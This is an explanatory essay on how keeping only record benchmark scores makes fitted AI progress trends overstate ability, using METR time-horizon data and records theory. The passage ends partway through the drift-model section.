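# Record-value bias when trend lines are fitted to state-of-the-art AI scores

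## What happens when only the best scores are kept

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI models, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Charts of AI progress often plot the state of the art (SOTA), which is the best score anyone has reported by a given date. Forecasters fit a line to those best scores and extend it to estimate when models will reach some level of ability. Every measured score is part ability and part luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. This can make a trend look steeper than it is, or only higher, or it can make almost no difference, depending mainly on how noisy the scores are and how fast the models really improve.

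### Ten models of equal ability

Suppose that developers release ten equally good models, one a month, and that each has a 60% chance of answering any given question on a 600-question test correctly. The scores will still differ, because 600 answers are a finite sample of what a model can do. The standard deviation of a score, roughly its typical distance from the long-run average, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. In order of release, the scores might be 59, 61.5, 58, 60, 63, 57.5, 61, 60.5, 62 and 59. A plot of all ten shows a flat scatter around 60, but a plot of only the best score to date rises from 59 to 61.5 and then to 63.

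Those three scores are records, meaning each is higher than every earlier score in the series. The highest score up to a given date is the running maximum. It stays flat between records and jumps at each one, so its graph looks like an irregular staircase. It can never go down, which is enough to make a chart of best scores rise even when ability stays the same.

How often the staircase climbs follows from a symmetry. Only luck separates the models, so each of the first n is equally likely to hold the highest score among them, and the chance that it belongs to the latest one is 1/n. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, call this the stick-shuffling argument, after a row of sticks in random order. Calculus leads to the same place. Write F(x) for the chance that a single score falls below x, and f(x) for the corresponding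 density. The nth score is a record if the n − 1 before it all fall below it, so

P(record at n) = ∫ f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx = ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = 1/n,

where the middle step substitutes u = F(x). The shape of the noise has dropped out. As Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, points out, the result holds for any continuous distribution.

The expected number of records among ten models is the sum of each model's chance of setting one, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. The count varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The chart rises in nine runs out of ten and stays flat only when the first model happens to score highest.

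The height of the staircase, unlike the number of steps, depends on the shape of the noise distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all ten do is F(x)¹⁰. For normally distributed noise, the highest score averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. Here that is 3.1 points, so the chart ends on average at 63.1% for models whose true level is 60%. Noise with a long upper tail produces a larger bias. The figure would be 1.93 standard deviations for exponentially distributed noise, but only 1.42 for noise spread evenly over a fixed range.

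| Models tested so far | Chance that the latest sets a record | Expected number of records | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 61.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.83 | 61.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.28 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.93 | 63.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.19 | 65.0% |

The gap between the expected best score and 60% is an example of record-value bias, which is the expected amount by which a record score, or a trend fitted to records, overstates the ability it is meant to measure because selecting the best scores favors lucky measurements. With three models, the gap is already more than half as large as it is with ten. It then grows more slowly, and going from ten models to a hundred adds less than two points.

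The example assumes that the scores are independent, the models are identical, and no two scores tie. Ties matter little here, since two equal models get the same score on 600 questions only about 2% of the time, but on a 30-question test they tie about 10% of the time. *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) treats the effects of rounding, which can produce ties, as a separate problem. The most important assumption is that the models are identical. Real improvement makes records more frequent and changes the size of the bias, sometimes leaving very little of it.

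### From a chart to a forecast date

Forecasters in this field fit most trend lines by least squares. They choose the intercept a and slope b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line a + bt, where t is the date. The line reaches a target T at t = (T − a)/b. Errors in a and b both affect this date, and an error in b matters more the further away the target is.

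In the ten-model example, a least-squares line fitted to the expected running maximum is about 60.5 + 0.294t, with t in months. The line reaches 70% in month 32, nearly two years after the last of the ten releases. But the models are not actually approaching 70%, and the chance that any one of them would score that high by luck is below one in a million.

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate curves upward, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, so forecasters fit the line to the logarithm. With base-2 logarithms and time in years, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and the fitted trend takes 1/b years to double. This is called the doubling time.

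The best-known trend of this kind tracks the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, the research organisation that measures it, pays experts to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and runs the model six times on each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. The model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded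 on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR fits an exponential trend because straight-line and hyperbolic trends matched the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 less well. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

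*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that starts from this line. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised her median guess to 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

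That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the November pace. With so much noise, luck could account for much of a new record. But this does not show that the line was too steep. Cotra judged in March that her forecasts had been much too conservative, and by November Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Record-value bias is one of several sources of error, and the others can outweigh it.

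Some of the uncertainty in a horizon is shared by all models, and selecting the best scores does not turn that part into bias. If METR's estimates of human time are off, for example, every model's horizon moves together, so the error does not affect which model ranks highest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. This is reassuring about the human times, but it leaves open whether luck particular to one model helps decide which models look best.

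### A bias that needs no cheating

Two other causes of misleading benchmark scores are easy to confuse with record-value bias. A model may have been trained on the test questions, so that its score reflects memory. Or a developer may tune a model to the test, or exploit a flaw in the grading, so that the score rises without a matching improvement in ability. Record-value bias can occur without either problem. In the ten-model example, every developer was honest and every score was an unbiased estimate of the model's ability, so the error came only from keeping the best score. Developers who report the best of several runs add another round of selection before the score reaches the chart.

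Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, use programs that predict coin flips as an example. No such program can be right more than half the time in the long run. A single program has a chance of about 0.0002 of getting at least 90% right on 20 flips, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. That program would appear to be able to predict coin flips, even with no overfitting or data leakage.

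Their second example is closer to a real leaderboard. A thousand classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), each with a true accuracy of 90%, take a test of 3,000 items, and the expected best score is 91.7%. That 1.7-point error is large compared with the differences that usually decide leaderboard rankings. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be better by enough for an ordinary significance test to tell it apart from the rest, but it would have only a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%. So a lucky record can also hide progress, and a flat stretch on a SOTA chart is weak evidence that improvement has stopped. In the same simulations, the expected best score fell to 91.0% when the classifiers differed in ability and tended to make the same mistakes, as is surely more typical of AI models built by similar methods on similar data.

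A model may score lower on fresh questions because its original score was lucky or because it had memorised the old answers, so the drop alone doesn't show which was the cause. Rerunning the model on the old questions helps somewhat, because a score raised by lucky answers on one run tends to fall on the next, while memorisation would keep it high.

This bias is an example of the winner's curse, which three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield described in 1971 in auctions of offshore oil leases. The oil under a tract was worth about the same to every company, but each had to estimate how much was there. The highest bid tended to come from the company that had overestimated most, so winning was a sign of having paid too much. The problem got worse with more bidders, just as the bias in a benchmark's top score gets worse with more models.

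Decision theorists know a close relative as the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. Applied to scores s₁, …, sₙ whose true values are μ₁, …, μₙ, the inequality reads

E[max(s₁, …, sₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ).

On average, the best of several unbiased scores is at least as high as the best true value. The average best score equals the best true value when the same model scores highest every time. This is nearly the case when one model is far ahead of the others, and the bias is largest when the models' true values are close.

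Regression to the mean is the same effect seen on a second measurement. If the record holder from the ten-model example answers another 600 questions, its expected score is 60%, an average drop of 3.1 points, even though the model has not changed.

### Records among improving competitors

Equal models, whose scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, are the simplest and oldest case. Chandler made the first study of records among such draws, according to *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021). The theory for models that improve, as AI models do, came from work on athletic records. Ballerini and Resnick described a population whose performances improve over time by writing the nth performance as Xₙ = Yₙ + cn, where Yₙ is random and c is the steady improvement per step. Franke and colleagues later studied this linear drift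 model with temperature records in a warming climate in mind. For benchmarks, the drift c is the true improvement from one candidate model to the next, so the ten equal models are the case c = 0.

Anyone fitting or judging an AI trend should first decide what the line is supposed to measure. The ability of the best existing model and the best score that anyone will report are different quantities, and luck is an error only in an estimate of the first. The next step is to estimate the size of the noise, in the same units as the scores, and how much of it is particular to each model. Those figures and a rough idea of the drift are enough to compute the expected bias before fitting anything. The forecaster should then choose which models to include before seeing the resulting date, since picking the rule that gives the most striking date is another way of selecting on luck. After fitting the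 trend, the forecaster should check it against the scores that the rule left out, and only then correct for bias, because correcting without checking may subtract a bias that was never there.

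## Deciding what the line should measure and how much of the scatter is noise

A forecaster who fits a line to record scores may want it to measure the ability of a typical new model, the true ability of the best model available, or the highest score anyone has reported. These three quantities differ whenever models released at about the same time differ in ability, so the same line can be exact for one of them and far off for another.

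### One line, three possible targets

Suppose again that developers release ten models, one a month, whose true abilities on some test average 60%. This time the abilities differ, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²) = 4.47 points. The highest of ten again averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score averages 66.9% and the highest true ability averages 66.2%.

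| What the forecaster wants to know | Average value after ten releases | Error from using the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of a typical new model | 60.0% | 6.9 points |
| True ability of the best model available | 66.2% | 0.7 points |
| Highest score reported | 66.9% | none |

The chart of records starts at 60% on average and climbs 6.9 points. None of that climb is progress in typical new models, because the tenth model is on average no better than the first. If the line is meant to measure the best model available, 6.2 points of the climb are real, because the best of ten models is on average better than a single model. If it is meant to measure the highest reported score, the records need no correction on the dates they are set. Between those dates, a line drawn through the record points alone passes a little above the flat stretches of the running maximum.

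The model with the highest score may not be the best. In this example its true ability averages 65.5%, so its score overstates its ability by 1.4 points, about twice as much as it overstates the ability of the best model available. The larger error matters more to someone choosing a model than to someone tracking the frontier.

What the trend line should measure depends on its use. If a forecasting question resolves on a leaderboard's top score, the forecaster shouldn't correct for luck, because the next record will contain luck too. But an assessment of how people could misuse AI should be based on the true ability of the best available model, so luck in the scores is a source of error.

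Published charts don't always distinguish these. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots the running maximum of METR's time horizons across 26 models, and summarises the chart as exponential growth in the length of software work that frontier AI can complete reliably. The plot is an exact history of the highest published estimate, but the summary is about ability, so any luck that helped some estimates set the record biases it upward. The horizons are also measured at a 50% chance of success, which is a low bar for "reliably". Missing models can cause an error in the other direction. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and after its May 2026 update it still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If one of those was the strongest model at its release, the highest published horizon was too low for the best model available.

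### Which errors can put the wrong model on top

A score has four parts:

score = trend + true spread + shared noise + own noise

or, for model i released at date tᵢ,

sᵢ = m(tᵢ) + uᵢ + c + eᵢ.

The trend m(t) is the average ability of models released at date t. The true spread uᵢ is how far model i's true ability lies above or below that average. Shared noise c is an error that moves all the scores together, for example because the test's questions happen to be easier than those it is meant to represent. Own noise eᵢ is an error in model i's score alone.

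Subtracting one model's score from another's removes c, so shared noise has no influence on which model ranks highest. It passes straight through the maximum:

max(s₁, …, sₙ) = c + max(m(t₁) + u₁ + e₁, …, m(tₙ) + uₙ + eₙ).

Every record moves up or down by c, so the gaps between records stay the same. True spread does affect the ranking, but a model that ranks first because of it really is better. Only own noise can make a model rank first when it isn't the best, so only own noise creates a spurious frontier.

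In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put wide error bars on each model's horizon. They computed these from 10,000 resamples, drawing families of related tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then runs. They argue that the errors are highly correlated between models, because tasks that take humans equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, and all models face the same tasks. A suite with too many easy or too many hard tasks therefore shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. For this reason, they are more confident in the slope of METR's trend than in the horizon of any one model.

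They also report that the average correlation between two models in which tasks they complete is about 0.73. If the errors in the horizons had the same correlation, own noise would make up 27% of the error variance, and its standard deviation would be √0.27 = 0.52 of the total standard deviation. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, put the usual error bars at about a factor of 2, or one doubling, in each direction. That implies a total standard deviation of about half a doubling, so the standard deviation of own noise would be about a quarter of a doubling. A typical horizon would then be about 20% too long or too short for reasons that affect that model alone.

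The true figure is probably larger. Part of the 0.73 arises because every model does better on tasks of a few seconds than on tasks of several hours, which is not an error. The same METR author described the error bars for comparisons between models as only a bit smaller, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The correlation argument is a good reason to trust the slope more than the levels, but a weaker reason to trust the order of the models near the top.

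Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a choice of tasks can favour a single model. In a March 2026 analysis, METR recomputed its horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of about 0.74 doublings. Almost all of the difference came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which involve machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded on four of these in 86–100% of runs, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this kind of optimisation problem, and the skill may well be real. But because a few tasks can move one model's horizon this far while hardly changing the others, the choice of tasks adds own noise as well as shared noise.

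### Four ways to estimate own noise

The simplest way is to run the same model several times on the same questions. The standard deviation of the scores then measures the luck in the model's answers, which is independent from one model to the next and therefore entirely own noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from having one set of questions instead of another equally good set. The variances add:

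total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

With only a few runs, the standard deviation of the final scores is a poor estimate of the noise. Computing the variance of the answers to each question and averaging over questions works much better. In Wang's simulation of a 100-question test run five times, the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second. The second method needs no extra runs, but it does need results for individual questions, which many leaderboards don't publish.

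Running a model repeatedly on the same questions doesn't show how much its score depends on which questions were chosen. To estimate that, a researcher can draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, and recompute the score many times (the bootstrap), or generate fresh questions where the benchmark allows it. *DERELAB* (2026), a generated test of reasoning from rules that have exceptions, used eight models and 20 fresh draws of questions. Over 94% of the variance in accuracy was common to all the draws, but that percentage depends on how different the models and the test conditions are. If the sample includes weak models, it can be high even when noise decides which of the top two comes first. A frontier analysis should therefore report the noise in points, alongside the gaps between the leading models.

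Resampling one model at a time also fails to separate the noise that models share from each model's own noise. A paired comparison removes the shared noise by taking the difference between two models' results on each question and computing the variance of those differences. Whatever made a question easy or hard for both models cancels out, leaving the two models' own noise.

Wang did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule that holds on most of the tests. For two models A and B of similar accuracy,

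Var[A − B] ≈ Var[A] = p(1 − p),

where p is the accuracy and the variances are per question. The rule leads to a useful estimate for an ordinary test. On 200 questions at 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. The difference between two equally noisy models contains own noise twice, once from each, so the own variance of a single model must be about half of its total variance. Taking square roots, about 2.5 of the 3.5 points differ between models. The shared part is also about 2.5 points, because the squares add up rather than the points themselves.

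Averaging many runs of the model reduces the 2.5 points of own noise, but not to zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the part of the paired error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half as large as the part due to luck in the answers. At a ratio of one half, the answers account for four-fifths of the own variance, and heavy averaging on the 200-question test would cut own noise from 2.5 points to about 1.1. More runs can't remove the rest, because some questions happen to suit one model better than another. On HumanEval, a 164-question programming test, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result if each has a separate error bar. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

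The split also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, most of the noise came from luck in the answers at a high temperature and from the choice of questions at a low one, while total noise stayed about the same. Almost identical scores from repeated runs at a low temperature therefore don't show that total noise is small.

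The fourth way is to measure the same models again with different tasks and see how the gaps between them change. This takes the most resources, but it catches errors that the other methods assume are absent, such as those from a prompt that happens to suit one model. Later measurements of record holders can also be used to test a published trend.

### How noisy small benchmarks are

Several groups have repeated runs on short mathematics tests, where noise is worst. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) covers nine models with 20 random seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). Its tests include AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American school competition, and a 40-problem set from AMC 2023. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports how much noise remains on AIME 2024 after averaging 16, 32 or 64 runs. For *Stepwise Think-Critique*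 (2025), researchers ran one model 128 times on each problem and split the results into 16 evaluations of eight runs each. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports eight runs on each of its tests, which include AIME and the science test GPQA.

Two papers test more recent systems. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of computer use, and *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of a small model that interprets images and video. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so multiplying a reported figure by that root gives the noise of a single run.

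| Source | Test | Reported standard deviation, in points | Implied for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* | AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | AIME 2024 | 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 (averages of 16, 32 and 64 runs) | 5.6 to 7.2 |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | AIME 2024 | 2.0 (averages of 8 runs) | 5.7 |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | AMC 2023, 83 problems | 0.9 (averages of 8 runs) | 2.5 |
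| *The Tell-Tale Norm* | AIME | below 5 | below 5 |
| *The Tell-Tale Norm* | GPQA | below 2 | below 2 |
| *cua-speedrun* | 50 OSWorld tasks | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| *VANTAGE-Bench* | Five image and video tasks | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

For a single run on AIME, a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation is 5 to 7 points, or about two problems out of 30. The 15 points at the top of the table is unlikely to be a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce one above √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points may instead be the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds.

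Averaging helps a great deal, but eight runs may not be enough. *Stepwise Think-Critique* originally reported 60.5% on AMC 2023 from one evaluation of eight runs, which was two standard deviations below the 62.3% average over all 16 evaluations. An equally large error upward would have been more likely to stay on a chart of records.

The OSWorld result suggests that run-to-run noise can be small for a strong model. GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four of the five, and on the other six in none. The standard deviation across runs was 1.8 points. It would have been 4.7 if every task had carried the same 87% chance of success. The averages fit four runs with identical scores and one that was 4 points lower because the two tasks with mixed results both failed, so that one run accounts for all of the measured variation.

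That steadiness doesn't show how the results would change with 50 other tasks. *VANTAGE-Bench* likewise cautions that the choice of questions is the dominant source of uncertainty in its own figures, and that repeated runs on fixed questions cannot measure it. The noise relevant to record-value bias is larger than run-to-run noise, which leaves out the effect of questions that happen to suit one model, but smaller than a full error bar, which includes the luck that all the models share.

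### What changed when METR measured its models again

METR's re-estimate of 14 models' horizons in January 2026 shows how far published horizons can move. The new suite had 228 tasks instead of 170. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73, and changed the description or the human time of 53 others. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

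METR published the two horizons side by side for seven of the models. The table shows the change between them in doublings. It also shows the width of each 95% interval in doublings, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the upper limit divided by the lower limit.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change in doublings | Old interval width in doublings | New interval width in doublings |
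|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

METR's estimate fell by 57% for GPT-4 1106 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. On the trend's logarithmic scale, the fall for GPT-4 1106 is about twice as large as the rise for GPT-5, although the percentages are similar. The new estimate for GPT-4 1106, 3.6 minutes, is also just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

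This change directly affects records. GPT-4 1106 led its predecessor, GPT-4 0314, by 0.65 doublings on the old suite but by only 0.04 on the new one. Opus 4.5 kept first place, but its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 1.07 doublings to 0.58.

If all the error had been shared, every model would have moved by the same number of doublings. The five newer models all rose, by 0.3 doublings on average with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but the two versions of GPT-4 fell. So the change was partly common to similar models, partly particular to each, and partly a difference between old and new models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The rise of newer models relative to older ones shortened METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which can be explained without any selection of lucky scores.

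For three of the models, we can separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, because METR ran the old tasks on both systems, Vivaria and Inspect. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 with the change to Inspect, then rose to 320 with the new tasks. The published rise of 11% therefore combines a fall of about 7% from the software and a rise of about 19% from the tasks. On the old tasks, the change to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78, but on the new tasks the two systems gave nearly equal results, 116 and 119 minutes, so its higher horizon is due to the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, going from 56 minutes to 59 with the new software and then to 60 with the new tasks.

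METR tested GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks with the old software, Vivaria, before the model became unavailable, so the switch to Inspect did not contribute to its 35% fall. No such test separates the effects of the tasks and the software for GPT-5 or GPT-4 1106. The software may have contributed to GPT-4 1106's fall, because GPT-4o dropped from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when only the software changed, and both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria in METR's paired t-tests. Still, METR attributes most of the changes across models to the tasks and to chance variation between runs.

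GPT-4's position on the scale also made its horizon more sensitive to luck. Fithian finds that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that succeeds on about half of the 4-minute tasks will succeed on nearly the same share of 8-minute tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky results are enough to double or halve its horizon. The same luck would move a two-hour horizon much less, because difficulty climbs steadily there.

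The software comparison also gives a rough figure for own noise, because the tasks were the same on both sides. Across the five models, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.39 doublings. Each change contains the luck of two measurements, so we divide by √2 to get about 0.27 doublings for one measurement, close to the quarter of a doubling implied by the 0.73 correlation. With only five models, the agreement may be a coincidence. The figure also includes differences in how well each system's prompts suited a model, and it leaves out luck in the choice of tasks.

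### Noise that grows with capability

On METR's old suite, the interval was 2.0 doublings wide for GPT-4 0314 and 3.5 for Opus 4.5. On the new suite, both are about 2.1 doublings wide. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, so it provides more evidence near Opus 4.5's horizon. But the interval Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, is again more than 3.5 doublings wide. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the new suite.

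When a model's horizon is near the top of a suite, a few chance failures on easy tasks can raise the estimate by hours. In METR's March 2026 analysis, replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and with so few tasks beyond its horizon to constrain the curve, it crossed 50% at a longer task length. This is own noise, since other models fail on different easy tasks or on none.

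Other errors near the top are shared between models but still tilt the trend, because they affect strong models more than weak ones. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths based on expert judgement fall within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which is a winner's curse among tasks. Correcting for it might lower the horizons of frontier models by around 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%, but could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the doubling time could change.

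A record tends to exceed the true value by some fraction of the own noise. If own noise grows over time, so does the excess, and the fitted line becomes too steep. If own noise stays constant, the excess can settle at a constant level, which doesn't change the slope. As a rough illustration, suppose that own noise is half of the total and that each record is too high by half a standard deviation of own noise. With the old intervals, the excess rises from about 0.13 doublings at GPT-4 0314 to 0.23 at Opus 4.5. That increase of 0.1 is less than 2% of the 5.7 doublings by which the measured horizon rose between those two models.

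The same 0.1 doublings of spurious growth is a larger share of the total in a short window. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, horizons on the old suite rose by only 1.07 doublings while the interval widened from 2.0 doublings to 3.5, and about 9% of that rise would be spurious. On the new suite, the two intervals are almost equally wide, so almost none of the rise would be spurious. Forecasters who fit only the last few records to catch a recent acceleration are using the part of the series where the noise and its growth are both likely to be largest.

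## How large the bias is and when it tilts the slope

A line through record scores is too steep only while the overstatement in each new record is growing, so the slope's bias depends on how the overstatement changes as more models appear. The linear drift model is simple enough that we can calculate this change.

### A race between improvement and luck

In the model, the nth candidate's score is Xₙ = Yₙ + cn, where the random part Yₙ has the same distribution for every candidate. The drift c is the average improvement from one candidate to the next, so with one release a month it is the monthly improvement. Yₙ includes real differences between candidates as well as noise in their scores, so the overstatement below is relative to the average candidate and may be only partly luck.

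Let Mₙ be the running maximum and Zₙ = Mₙ − cn its height above the trend. When a new candidate arrives, the trend rises by c, and the running maximum either stays where it was or jumps to the new score. Hence

Zₙ = max(Zₙ₋₁ − c, Yₙ).

Each new candidate lowers Z by c, and occasionally a lucky score raises it again. Z tends to rise when it is small, because most new scores beat the record, and mostly falls when it is large, because few do. The gains and losses balance on average at some level in between. With positive drift, Z therefore levels off, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Without drift, Z never falls, so it keeps growing, as it did for the ten equal models.

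Z is a Markov chain, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value and new randomness. Borovkov (1999), in *On records and related processes for sequences with trends*, proved limit theorems for such chains, including conditions under which they settle into a stable pattern. Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, allowed the random parts to be correlated as long as their statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and illustrated the results with 400- and 800-metre races. Allowing for correlation matters for AI because successive models from one developer may share the same quirks.

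### An exact answer for Gumbel noise

To find the level at which Z settles, we have to choose a distribution for Y. Most choices lead to integrals with no simple solution, but Franke and colleagues show that the Gumbel distribution gives an exact answer. This distribution is the approximate law of the largest of many independent draws from a normal or exponential population. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below y is

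F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/s)),

where the scale s sets the width. The standard deviation is 1.28s, and the upper tail is longer than the lower one.

Gumbel noise is solvable because moving the distribution up by a is the same as raising F to a power:

F(y − a) = F(y)^w, with w = e^(a/s).

If w is a whole number, F(y)^w is the chance that w independent draws all fall below y. Improving a model by an amount a therefore has the same effect on its score as giving it w draws instead of one and keeping the best. Model k in effect gets wₖ = e^(ck/s) draws. With s = 1 and c = 0.1, each model gets 10.5% more draws than the one before. The algebra also works when w is not a whole number.

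The running maximum after n models is the highest number on all the tickets issued so far. The chance that it falls below x is F(x)^Wₙ, where Wₙ is the total number of tickets. Summing the geometric series gives

Wₙ = w₁ + … + wₙ = e^(cn/s) × (1 − e^(−nc/s)) / (1 − e^(−c/s)).

The latest model sets a record if it holds the highest ticket. All tickets are equally likely to be the highest, so the record rate is the latest model's share of them:

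pₙ = wₙ / Wₙ = (1 − e^(−c/s)) / (1 − e^(−nc/s)).

As the drift shrinks to zero, this becomes the 1/n of the equal-models case.

Holding W tickets instead of one raises the average best number by s ln W. The running maximum is therefore s ln Wₙ above the average for a single ticket, while the latest model is s ln wₙ above it. The difference is the expected overstatement:

Bₙ = s ln Wₙ − s ln wₙ = −s ln pₙ.

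The overstatement is larger when records are rarer. If one model in ten sets a record, the running maximum is on average s ln 10, or about 2.3s, above the average new model.

The same formula holds for a record score on the day a model sets it. Because all the tickets are alike, the value of the highest number says nothing about which model holds it. Learning that the latest model holds it therefore doesn't change the distribution of the value. In symbols,

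P(record at n and Mₙ ≤ x) = pₙ × F(x)^Wₙ,

which is the product of the two separate probabilities. At any given date, then, a record point and the running maximum have the same expected offset.

Ballerini (1987) proved in *Another characterization of the type I extreme value distribution* that Gumbel noise is the only noise that gives this independence in the linear drift model. More generally, He and Borovkov (2019) explain in *Limit theorems for record indicators in threshold F^α-schemes* that independent scores have this property essentially only when their distributions are all powers of a common distribution, which is the lottery-ticket structure.

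The ticket argument also applies to a record that has stood for a while. If j newer models have failed to beat it, the record is still Bₙ above the latest model's average, but its holder's ability is cj below the latest model's. If Y is all luck, the record overstates its holder's ability by Bₙ + cj. At a drift of 0.1, a record that ten newer models have failed to beat probably contains 1.0 more luck than one set today.

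### From a tilt to an offset

The table shows a series with s = 1 and c = 0.1, so true ability rises by one unit of noise scale every ten models.

| Models so far | Record rate | True rise since the first model | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.4 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.9 | 2.21 |
| 40 | 9.7% | 3.9 | 2.33 |
| Long-run limit | 9.5% | – | 2.35 |

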